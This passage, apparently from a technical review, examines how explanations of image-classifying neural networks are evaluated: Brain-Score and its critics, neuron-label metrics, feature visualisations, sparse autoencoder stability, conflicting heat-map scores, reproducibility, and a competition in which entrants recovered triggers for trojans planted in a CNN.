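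The networks in these experiments all score highly on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the primate visual system, except for the two FocalNets, which nobody had submitted to it. Much of the benchmark compares networks with recordings from monkeys' brains. It fits a weighted sum of a network's activations to a neuron's responses to some images, then measures how well that sum predicts the neuron's responses to others. It also includes behavioural tests, among them error consistency. Klein and colleagues estimated confidence intervals for the error consistency scores and found that any of the top ten networks could have ranked second.

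Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that a network can predict brain activity or behaviour well without working like the brain. Their main reason is that different features can occur together in the test images, which also made the wolf classifier hard to explain. Suppose a brain recognises wolves by shape and a network recognises them by snow. If every wolf in the test photographs stands in snow, the network's activations will predict the brain's responses very well.

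Such coincidences are common in natural photographs because shape, texture and background usually change together. Biscione and colleagues, who include Bowers, cite a 2024 conference poster in which Malhotra and Bowers found that Brain-Score's predictions for two visual areas depend largely on scene backgrounds, more than on the objects. Bowers and colleagues therefore want experiments that vary one factor and keep the others constant, as psychologists do. They argue that networks often fail such tests.

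In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), several of whom work on Brain-Score, reply that the critics reject the leading models without offering a better one, and that building a separate model for every psychological effect would fragment the field. They want to test all models on one public platform and keep adding experiments to it, because a complete theory of vision must predict responses to any image. In another reply, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis. When one network fails an experiment, researchers learn that this network is wrong and can build a better one.

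These are good reasons to keep using networks and broad benchmarks. A model that explains one illusion but can't recognise a chair is a poor theory of vision. But the replies don't remove the problem of coincidences, because a larger collection of ordinary photographs will contain the same coincidences. Passing a controlled experiment doesn't prove that a network shares a mechanism with human vision either. Biscione and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could probably build networks that succeed on many of the MindSet tests.

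The two approaches also work well together. Imagen got a surprising score on a broad benchmark, and an experiment that changed only the sharpness of the images then undermined the popular explanation for the score. Brain-Score now includes some psychological experiments, three of which are also in MindSet.

The remaining disagreement is largely about averaging. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tests, and a network scores 0.6 on 49 of them and zero on the one that separates shape from background. Its average is 0.588, so it would rank above a network that scores 0.58 on all 50. Finding out whether the first network recognises objects by their shape requires looking at its score on the test it failed.

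## Does an explanation hold for images it was not built from?

Someone may label a unit "dog" because the nine photographs that activate it most strongly show dogs. They would need separate evidence for each broader conclusion: that the unit responds to dogs in other photographs too, that most units in the network have equally clear labels, or that a second network trained in the same way would also contain a dog unit.

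### Precision and recall of a label

In an invented example, a unit is active on 500 of 10,000 images. The label "dog" fits 200 images, and 150 of these activate the unit. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat a label as a prediction that the unit will be active, which gives two measures:

precision = images with both / images that fit the label = 150/200 = 75%

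recall = images with both / images that activate the unit = 150/500 = 30%

Someone who uses the label to predict which images activate the unit will be right about three out of four dog photographs, but will miss 350 of the 500 images that activate it. If the 15 strongest images all show dogs, a person who looks only at those will think the label is perfect.

Researchers often check a label by asking people whether it describes the images that activate a unit most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall, and only for the strongest activations. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and cats. The label "animal" has perfect recall, because recall doesn't count the bears and flamingos that leave the unit inactive. Precision has the opposite weakness, since it is perfect for "dog" even though that label leaves out the cats. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions over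 all images, is also a poor measure for rare features. In this invented example, "dog" has an accuracy of 96%, but a label that fits no image at all would get 95%.

To find better measures, Oikarinen and colleagues took labels that described units well and made them worse. They either removed the label from a random half of the images it fitted or added it to as many randomly chosen wrong images as there were right ones. A useful measure's score should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 measures clearly passed, including the F₁ score, intersection over union, and the ordinary correlation between label and activation. Both of CoSy's measures failed when labels were removed. Passing is only a minimum requirement, but correlation also did best at separating right labels from wrong ones on units with known functions, such as output units.

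### What the strongest images leave out

A label based only on the images that activate a unit most strongly can ignore images that account for most of the unit's effect on the network. Oikarinen and Weng measured this in a ResNet-50 by setting one unit at a time to zero and recording how the network's performance changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. On average, the 100 images that activated a unit most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. The top tenth of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

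These figures may understate the importance of the strongest images, because the calculation adds up the size of every change. Thousands of tiny changes on ordinary images therefore make up a large part of the total, even if none of them alters an answer. But only a very large correction would make 100 images representative of the whole.

Lower activations can also have a different cause from the highest ones. For example, one ResNet-50 unit responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Another unit in the same layer responds mostly to birds, but how strongly depends on the kind of bird. The label "bird" would hold over much of that unit's activation range, while a label naming the kind in its strongest images would be too narrow.

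### Asking people about the whole range

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that checking a label on all 50,000 images, with three raters per image, costs about $600. Their method uses only 90 images and two raters, which lowers the cost to $0.72.

Choosing the 90 images uniformly at random would not work for rare labels, because about nine in ten such samples would contain no examples of a label that fits 50 of the 50,000 images. The researchers instead used SigLIP to estimate whether the label fits each image, and drew an image more often when both this estimate and the unit's activation were far from average. To correct for the uneven sampling, they counted an image a tenth as much if it was ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling. This method reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with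 about one-thirtieth as many images.

Raters also make mistakes, about 13% of the time in a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard". When a label is rare, wrong "yes" answers can outnumber right ones. The study therefore combines the answers with Bayes' rule. If p is the probability that the label fits before anyone has looked, and η is the error rate, then after two "yes" answers the probability is

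p(1 − η)² / [p(1 − η)² + (1 − p)η²]

With η = 13%, two "yes" answers raise the probability from p = 1% to only 31%, but from p = 50% to 98%. A majority vote would treat both cases as certain. The researchers analysed the answers twice, once with p = 1% for every image and once with SigLIP's estimate as p.

They compared five labelling methods on 100 random units from a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer. In this comparison, Oikarinen and Weng's method, linear explanations, could use only one concept per unit. Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to describe the images that activate a unit most strongly. The table gives the average correlation between label and activation.

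| Method | ResNet-50, p = 1% | ResNet-50, p from SigLIP | Transformer, p = 1% | Transformer, p from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that linear explanations ranked first because, of the five methods, only this one fits its labels to the whole range of activations. The two methods based on large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did not beat the simpler ones overall, possibly because they describe the most strongly activating images too specifically.

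The low scores matter more than the ranking. A correlation of 0.2 means the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Rating errors explain part of the low scores, but the best one-concept labels still reached only 0.24 and 0.30 when SigLIP replaced the raters.

The ranking is less secure. SigLIP helped to produce the winning labels, choose the images and, in half of the analyses, weigh the answers. With p fixed at 1%, the winner's lead over the runner-up is only slightly larger than its statistical uncertainty. The researchers also used ImageNet's validation images to produce most of the labels and to test them, although *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends separate sets. This probably changed the scores very little, because a single phrase can't easily overfit 50,000 images. Still, the study shows only how well labels hold beyond the strongest images, not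 how well they hold on new ones.

### Do visualisations and photographs take the same path?

Feature visualisations are synthetic, so the network might process them quite differently from the photographs they are supposed to explain. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the output units of InceptionV1. Each of these units stands for a class, so the experimenters knew which photographs its visualisation should resemble.

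For every layer, they correlated the activations of pairs of images. Let s_same be the average correlation for two photographs of the same class, s_diff for two photographs of different classes, and s_vis for a visualisation and a photograph of the class it depicts. The result is

path similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Suppose in one layer cat photographs correlate at 0.50 with each other, at 0.30 with photographs of other classes, and at 0.34 with the cat visualisation. The path similarity is then (0.34 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.2. A score of 1 would mean the visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other.

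The similarity was close to zero through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a cat visualisation produced activations about as different from a cat photograph's as a picture of a pizza would. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level detail, but they expected agreement in the middle layers, which respond to features such as object parts. They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images.

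That conclusion goes somewhat further than the measurement, because a unit can be active without affecting the output. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) describe a ResNet-50 unit that responded strongly to the background of a photograph but was irrelevant to a later unit that detects ears. Cat photographs may have sofas and lawns in common as well as paws, so a visualisation without a sofa would get a lower similarity score even if it activated all the units that matter for "cat". Comparing only the activations that contribute to the class score would be a fairer test.

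The experiment also used a single visualisation method, from 2017. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the comparison with images made by changing a photograph to activate a unit more strongly, with a penalty for moving too far from the photograph's original activations. On average, these images were closer to photographs of the class than the photographs were to each other, while conventional visualisations again did badly. The starting photograph and the penalty build in part of this similarity, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be if the method started from noise.

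VITAL adjusts an image until the distribution of its activations in several layers matches that of real reference images, rather than maximising the activation. This should make the image's path through the network more natural, again partly because the method optimises for this match. But for units inside the network, the references are the image patches that activate the unit most, so the visualisation is limited to the same narrow range.

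### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also ask when a visualisation is guaranteed to be informative. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for image x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their theory assumes perfect visualisations: the user gets the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. The user must then predict f(x) for any other image x.

Guessing the midpoint between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. The researchers prove that no way of interpreting the visualisations guarantees a smaller error if the user knows only that f comes from a neural network, even one trained in the usual way. For every such function, there is another with identical visualisations for which the user's prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

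Knowing where a function is lowest and highest, and its values there, does not determine its values elsewhere. For example, let x be the value of a single pixel, from 0 to 1. The functions x, x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ all have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 they equal 0.5, about 0.001 and about 0.999.

Even strong assumptions about f help little. If f is linear and the image has one pixel, the two extremes determine f completely, but with two pixels they don't. For example, 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ have the same extremes but give 0.9 and 0.1 for the image (1, 0). If the activation changes slowly enough between similar images, though, the user can at least tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

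The theorems concern the worst case over all possible images, including noise that no camera would produce. Users also know what photographs look like, and a trained unit is not an arbitrary function. Synthetic images can therefore still help in practice, even without a guarantee. In the 2020 experiment by Borowski and colleagues, they helped people predict a unit's response to extreme photographs. The same reasoning applies to the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, which also show its activation at only a few points.

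### Hand-picked and random features

Even a label that holds for all images describes only one feature, and the examples shown in publications tend to be attractive ones that may be unusual. Borowski and colleagues compared randomly selected units with units picked as especially interpretable in the 2017 paper that introduced the visualisation method. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant with either synthetic images or photographs as references.

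This is only weak evidence that hand-picking units does no harm. The comparison had ten participants, and the hand-picked units all came from one type of branch in the network. The test photographs were also extreme, which made the task easy with random units too. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later scored units automatically and found that scores varied widely within the same network, so a researcher who shows only the highest-scoring units will give a very misleading picture of the rest.

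Random sampling solves this problem and lets the researcher state the uncertainty. If 70 of 100 randomly chosen units have a good label, the share in the whole layer is probably between 61% and 79%. That estimate covers only the layer the units came from. Oikarinen and colleagues note, for example, that methods based on Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers than on the late layers tested in the crowdsourcing study.

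### Do the same features return after retraining?

The features of a sparse autoencoder depend on its training as well as on the network. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained autoencoders four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. To compare two runs, they paired each feature direction dᵢ in one dictionary with a direction d′ᵢ in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity:

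stability = (1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)

Here n is the number of features, and the cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For DINOv2, the TopK autoencoder, a common type, scored only 0.54. Fel and colleagues take a value of about 0.5 to mean roughly that half of the features return and half are new. The average alone can't show this, because it would be the same if every feature returned partly changed, with a cosine of about 0.5.

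To fix this, they require each feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which keeps the autoencoder from choosing directions far from the data. In practice, they average 32,000 cluster centres and allow small deviations. This version scored 0.93 and reproduced the activations almost as well as the TopK autoencoder (R² of 0.893 against 0.895).

Some of the gain may come from how the runs are initialized. The published pseudocode uses the cluster centres as the initial features, so runs that share the centres also start with the same dictionary. More generally, a method that returned the same arbitrary dictionary every time would have perfect stability.

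Fel and colleagues therefore also tested whether the features correspond to something real. They made collages of four objects and checked whether a single feature could detect a given object. For DINOv2, features from the new autoencoder were right 94% of the time, compared with 81% for the TopK version. Each set contained between 9 and 20 different objects, so if all were equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time. The new features did much better than this constant answer, while the TopK features did little better on some sets.

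A stability figure depends on the autoencoder and the measure as much as on the network. Colin and colleagues used different autoencoders and a different criterion, and found most of DINOv2's features again in a second run.

All four runs also used the same copy of DINOv2, so they show whether another autoencoder would find the same features in that network, but not whether a retrained DINOv2 would contain them. To test that, researchers would have to retrain DINOv2 and compare features by their activations on the same images, because the units of two separately trained networks have no common order.

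Testing more units can't replace this step. Suppose 64% of the units in one network have good labels, compared with 60% in a network with a different design. If retraining the first network can change its figure by five points, the comparison can't show that the designs caused the difference, even with thousands of units from each network.

### Stating how far a claim reaches

Researchers who claim that an explanation generalizes should state which images and features they sampled and how, what range of activations they tested, and how many independently trained networks they used. From the crowdsourcing study, they could claim that for 100 random units in a late layer of one ResNet-50, the best method's one-concept labels had an average correlation of about 0.2 with activation across ImageNet's validation images. To claim that short labels describe the units of ResNet-50s in general, they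 would need to find much higher correlations and to test units from other layers, photographs from other sources and several separately trained copies of the network.

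## Can outsiders repeat a test and reach the same verdict?

Researchers who doubt a published explanation can rerun the original analysis to see whether the reported numbers follow from the data. They can also repeat the experiment with new images or participants. For a heat-map test, they need the exact images, the code with all its settings, and either the network's weights or adequate access to its outputs. For a study with human participants, they also need every raw response, including those the experimenters excluded.

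### What different kinds of access allow

Dembinsky and colleagues sorted their 41 groups of automatic tests by how far each depends on the network and the data. Thirteen groups need only the explanation and the image, and thirteen use the network's outputs or activations. Seven change the image, and six change the network, for example by retraining it. The other two need a special setup, such as images with a planted answer. The table applies the same idea to the experiments in earlier sections.

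| What outsiders have | What they can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Published maps and images | Whether maps overlap with objects or resemble an edge detector's output | Whether the network uses the marked regions |
| An interface that returns only the top answer | Whether adding or hiding a cue switches the answer, and whether errors match people's | Small changes in confidence |
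| An interface that returns class scores | Deletion and insertion curves, and new RISE maps | Gradient maps, randomisation tests and labels for units |
| The weights | All of the above, plus gradients and units | Whether a retrained network would behave the same way |
| Raw human responses | Exclusions, confidence intervals and alternative analyses | Whether new participants would respond the same way |

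Suppose a company offers a chest X-ray classifier only through a public interface, and claims that it ignores hospital tags. Outsiders can test this claim by adding tags to X-rays and counting how often the diagnosis changes. They couldn't test a claim that a certain unit in the model detects fluid in the lungs, because the interface doesn't show activations. Even the tag test may be hard to repeat later, since the company can replace the model. A different result could then mean that the first study was wrong or that the model has changed.

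The owner of a network can alter it to make some explanations misleading, so checks should not rely on explanations the owner supplies.

### Six scores for the same heat maps

Even with full access, two groups can reach different verdicts by choosing different measures. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, scored eight heat-map methods on ImageNet validation photographs, using public weights for VGG16 and ResNet-50. Three of their six measures were insertion, deletion and ROAD. The fourth, average drop, multiplies the image by the map, which fades the pixels with low importance, and measures how much of the class score is lost:

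average drop = max(0, f(x) − f(S · x)) / f(x)

Here f is the class score, x is the image and S is the map, scaled between 0 and 1. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the drop is 33%. The fifth measure is the share of images whose score rises after the same multiplication. The sixth, the pointing game, is the share of maps whose highest-valued pixel lies inside a box around the object.

These are four of the scores for ResNet-50. AdaSISE is a variant of RISE that uses the network's own channels as masks, and TAME trains an extra network component to draw the maps.

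| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 0.170 | 14.0% |
| AdaSISE | 0.635 | 0.129 | 0.166 | 47.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 0.201 | 15.0% |
| TAME | 0.611 | 0.176 | 0.206 | 27.5% |
| LRP | 0.603 | 0.071 | 0.199 | 66.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.501 | 0.088 | 0.238 | 94.8% |
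| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.292 | 96.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.447 | 97.0% |

Vandersmissen and Oramas found that the four methods with the best insertion scores had the four worst deletion scores. They also found that the pointing game was almost unrelated to the other measures, and they advise against using it to judge explanations.

### Three methods in opposite orders

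Three methods from this table are enough to show how the choice of measure decides the winner.

| Method | Insertion | Rank | Deletion | Rank | Average rank | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 1 | 0.134 | 3 | 2 | 0.508 |
| LRP | 0.603 | 2 | 0.071 | 2 | 2 | 0.532 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 | 3 | 0.059 | 1 | 2 | 0.441 |

On the same maps, photographs and network, the insertion and deletion rankings of the three methods are exactly opposite, with a rank correlation of −1. Someone who reports only insertion will therefore recommend RISE, while someone who reports only deletion will recommend Integrated Gradients. Averaging the two ranks gives a three-way tie, and subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score puts LRP first.

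### Sparse and smooth maps

Vandersmissen and Oramas suspected that much of the disagreement came from differences in how sparse the maps are. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad give high importance to scattered pixels, while RISE and Grad-CAM spread it over large areas. To test this, they blurred the Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps and scored them again.

| Measure | Integrated Gradients | The same, blurred | SmoothGrad | The same, blurred |
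|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.387 | 0.565 |
| Deletion | 0.059 | 0.134 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| ROAD | 0.292 | 0.213 | 0.447 | 0.185 |
| Average drop | 96.9% | 45.0% | 97.0% | 49.1% |

Blurring a map adds no information about the network, yet it moved SmoothGrad from last place to third on ROAD, ahead of Grad-CAM. Some of the improvement may be real, because blurring also removes noise. But a comparison of sparse and smooth methods depends partly on the texture of their maps.

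Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude that insertion and deletion define a good explanation in opposite ways. They cite correlations of −0.64 to −0.72 between the two scores, adjusted so that higher is better for both. However, they calculated each correlation across photographs for a single method. When a network is very confident about a photograph, its class score tends to stay high throughout both tests, which improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score whatever the map looks like. The scores in the first table are better evidence because they compare methods on the same photographs.

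The ROAD scores in that table suggest that part of the conflict is an artefact. ROAD removes the most important pixels, as deletion does, but fills the gaps less noticeably. Yet its ranking of the eight methods correlates at 0.90 with the insertion ranking and at −0.33 with the deletion ranking. If insertion and deletion disagreed only because restoring and removing pixels measure different things, ROAD's ranking should be closer to deletion's. (Vandersmissen and Oramas write that gradient methods do well on ROAD, but in their table these methods come last.) Sparse maps probably get good deletion scores partly because replacing scattered pixels creates harsh speckle. ROAD is biased against sparse maps, because it gives an isolated missing pixel almost its original colour back. Eight methods on one network are also too few to settle the question.

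### The same description, different numbers

The study also shows why outsiders need the code. In an earlier version of the paper, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) reported an insertion score of 0.492 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, compared with 0.616 in the later version. The score for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.237 to 0.500, although both versions describe the same default setting, which replaces single pixels with the average colour.

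The earlier version used 5,000 photographs from 100 classes, and the later one describes the full validation set of 1,000 classes. Different photographs should have affected the deletion scores too, but none of those changed by more than 0.02. Starting the insertion test from a blurred photograph instead of a uniform image would raise only the insertion scores, but the later version doesn't report this change.

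The six methods that appear in both versions rank in the same order on insertion, so an outsider working from the written description might have confirmed the ranking but not reproduced the numbers. The later version has a working link to the code, where the earlier one had only a placeholder.

### Unreliable measures or different properties?

A much larger comparison also found conflicting rankings. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, tested 17 methods with 20 measures on photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes. They grouped the measures by whether they were meant to assess faithfulness, stability under small changes, or simplicity. They then tested whether the measures in each group agreed on each method's rank more closely than random ranks would.

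For image networks, the measures agreed on three methods in most cases, including Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many starting images. For four others, including occlusion and gradient × input, agreement was significantly better than random in only about 27% of cases. The test could easily have missed moderate agreement among the remaining rankings, because the groups contain only 11, 6 and 3 measures.

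Measures can agree without being valid. The three measures of simplicity agreed almost perfectly, but they scored Grad-CAM maps as more complex than noisy pixel maps. Klein, Lüth and colleagues think this is because all three treat each pixel separately, so they don't account for a smooth patch being easier to read than scattered dots.

Random and deliberately wrong maps can show whether a measure is unreliable. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) tested a measure that checks whether deleting the marked pixels lowers the class score, and found that the measure didn't separate real maps from random ones. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately absurd method called Fake-CAM that outscores leading methods on existing measures. This can happen with average drop because a map that gives every pixel full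 importance leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score of 0% although it explains nothing.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) attributes unstable rankings to the explanation methods' different mathematical aims, not just to measurement noise. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) advise researchers to rule out differences in setup before calling a disagreement between methods substantive. They should check that both methods explain the same output, divide the image into the same units and use the same reference image, and that neither result is a rough approximation.

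*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that the results of perturbation tests depend on the size of the altered regions, how they are filled, and whether the score is for the predicted class or the correct one. Vandersmissen and Oramas always used the correct class, but their ResNet-50 misclassified about 24% of photographs. An outsider who used the predicted class would explain a different output for each of those photographs.

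Disagreement between two measures doesn't by itself show which explanation is right. A measure that rates random maps as highly as real ones is unreliable. But if both measures detect a planted answer, reject random maps, and still disagree when their settings match, they probably measure different properties. Researchers should then report both results, because an average would hide the difference.

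### Shared software and reporting rules

Two groups may program the same formula differently, and shared software removes this one source of disagreement. *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023) introduced a toolkit for this purpose, which now offers more than 35 measures. Others continue to extend it. For example, *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) added a new way to compute quality scores.

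People who run the same code can still reach different verdicts, because they choose their own settings. The Quantus documentation gives an example in which one setting, the fill for removed pixels, influences the ranking of methods. A mistake in shared code would also affect everyone who uses it, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between independently written programs.

The 2025 review by Dembinsky and colleagues helps researchers find suitable measures, and excludes four that the reviewers considered flawed or irrelevant. They recommend using several complementary measures with different reasonable settings, and comparing the results with random baselines. However, they didn't run the measures against each other, so the review doesn't show which ones agree in practice. They also found that few measures have a clear threshold for a good explanation.

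Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that studies of heat maps and similar explanations should report:

- Three items define the question: the network and the output explained, what counts as a feature and how the map is displayed, and the reference image.
- Four describe the method: how it represents a missing feature, its path or sampling scheme, its mathematical guarantees, and its approximations and random seeds.
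- Three concern the evidence: the result of a randomisation test, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

They present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It would have exposed several of the differences described above, but it doesn't require the code or the weights. One of their own examples gives an insertion score of 0.74 for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 without stating how the test filled the missing pixels or how many it restored at a time, so a reader couldn't reproduce the score. A reported pass can also omit a choice that affected the result. Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients as having passed the 2018 randomisation tests, although that result depended on whether the similarity measure kept the signs.

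### Raw responses and exclusion rules

When experimenters release their human data, other researchers can use it to investigate new questions. For instance, researchers used data from the 2023 comparison of nine networks to test automatic judges, and a later control cast doubt on the comparison's scores.

Outsiders can check much less from summary figures than from detailed results. A figure based on majority votes, such as the one in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, doesn't show whether the three people who answered each question usually agreed or often split two to one. The paper promises to release the detailed results, which would let others find out.

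Exclusions can also change a result. The experiment with wolves, leaves and foxes left out more than a third of its participants, and the comparison of nine networks left out about four in ten responses. Removing so many is not suspicious in itself, because some crowd workers click at random. The danger is that experimenters could try several rules and keep the one that gives the best result. Suppose heat maps have no effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive. If four rules gave independent results, the chance that at least one would show an effect is

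1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

The real figure would be lower, since the four analyses would share most of their data, but still above 5%.

Publishing the exclusion rule before collecting any data prevents experimenters from choosing it to suit their results. But a rule published in advance that excludes everyone who fails a difficult practice round may still leave only unusually skilled participants, whose results won't apply to ordinary users. Outsiders can test for this only if the experimenters also release the excluded responses.

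### Competitions with hidden answers

A competition can go further by keeping the correct answer from entrants. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes one that used the network with 12 planted trojans from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. In the first challenge, entrants produced pictures or captions to help people recognise the 12 triggers. For each method, 100 people chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. With the best earlier tool, people had answered correctly 49% of the time, and an image generator by Yun and colleagues beat that. But these triggers were already public, so entrants could have adjusted their methods until the right object appeared.

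The second challenge removed that possibility. The network also contained four secret trojans, and entrants had to work out their triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

| Entry | Triggers found | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolson (TextCAVs) | 4 | None |
| Yun and colleagues (RFLA-Gen2) | 4 | None |
| Tagade and Rumbelow (Prototype Generation) | 3 | Christmas tree |
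| Moore and colleagues (FEUD) | 3 | Basket |
| Nguyen (SNAFUE) | 1 | Barrel, white dog, boxing gloves |

This is strong evidence that some tools can reveal an unknown trigger, because random guessing would almost never produce "carrot". The triggers were also not obvious, since they produced the planted answer in only 18% to 40% of attempts. The organisers accepted "flowerpot" for the potted plant, which seems fair, but a competition with closer results would need a rule for near matches.

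Finding a natural shortcut would be harder. The entrants knew that the network contained four trojans and that the triggers were objects that occur naturally in photographs, whereas a hospital doesn't know whether its network has a shortcut. The two methods that found all four triggers can also compare the suspect network with a clean one, which the hospital may not have. The competition didn't measure false alarms because it didn't include a trojan-free network as a test case.

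The result also depends on who uses the tool. TextCAVs converts words into directions in the network's activations and measures how strongly each one affects a class, so users can test their own guesses one after another. *TextCAVs* (2024) presents the four discoveries as a sign that the method has potential for this kind of interactive debugging. Another user might try different words and miss a trigger.

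Casper and colleagues add that triggers based on the style of a whole image, such as a wood-grain effect, remain hard to find. All four secret triggers were objects, so the hidden part of the competition didn't test this weakness. The organisers have published the four answers, so a new competition would need new secret triggers.
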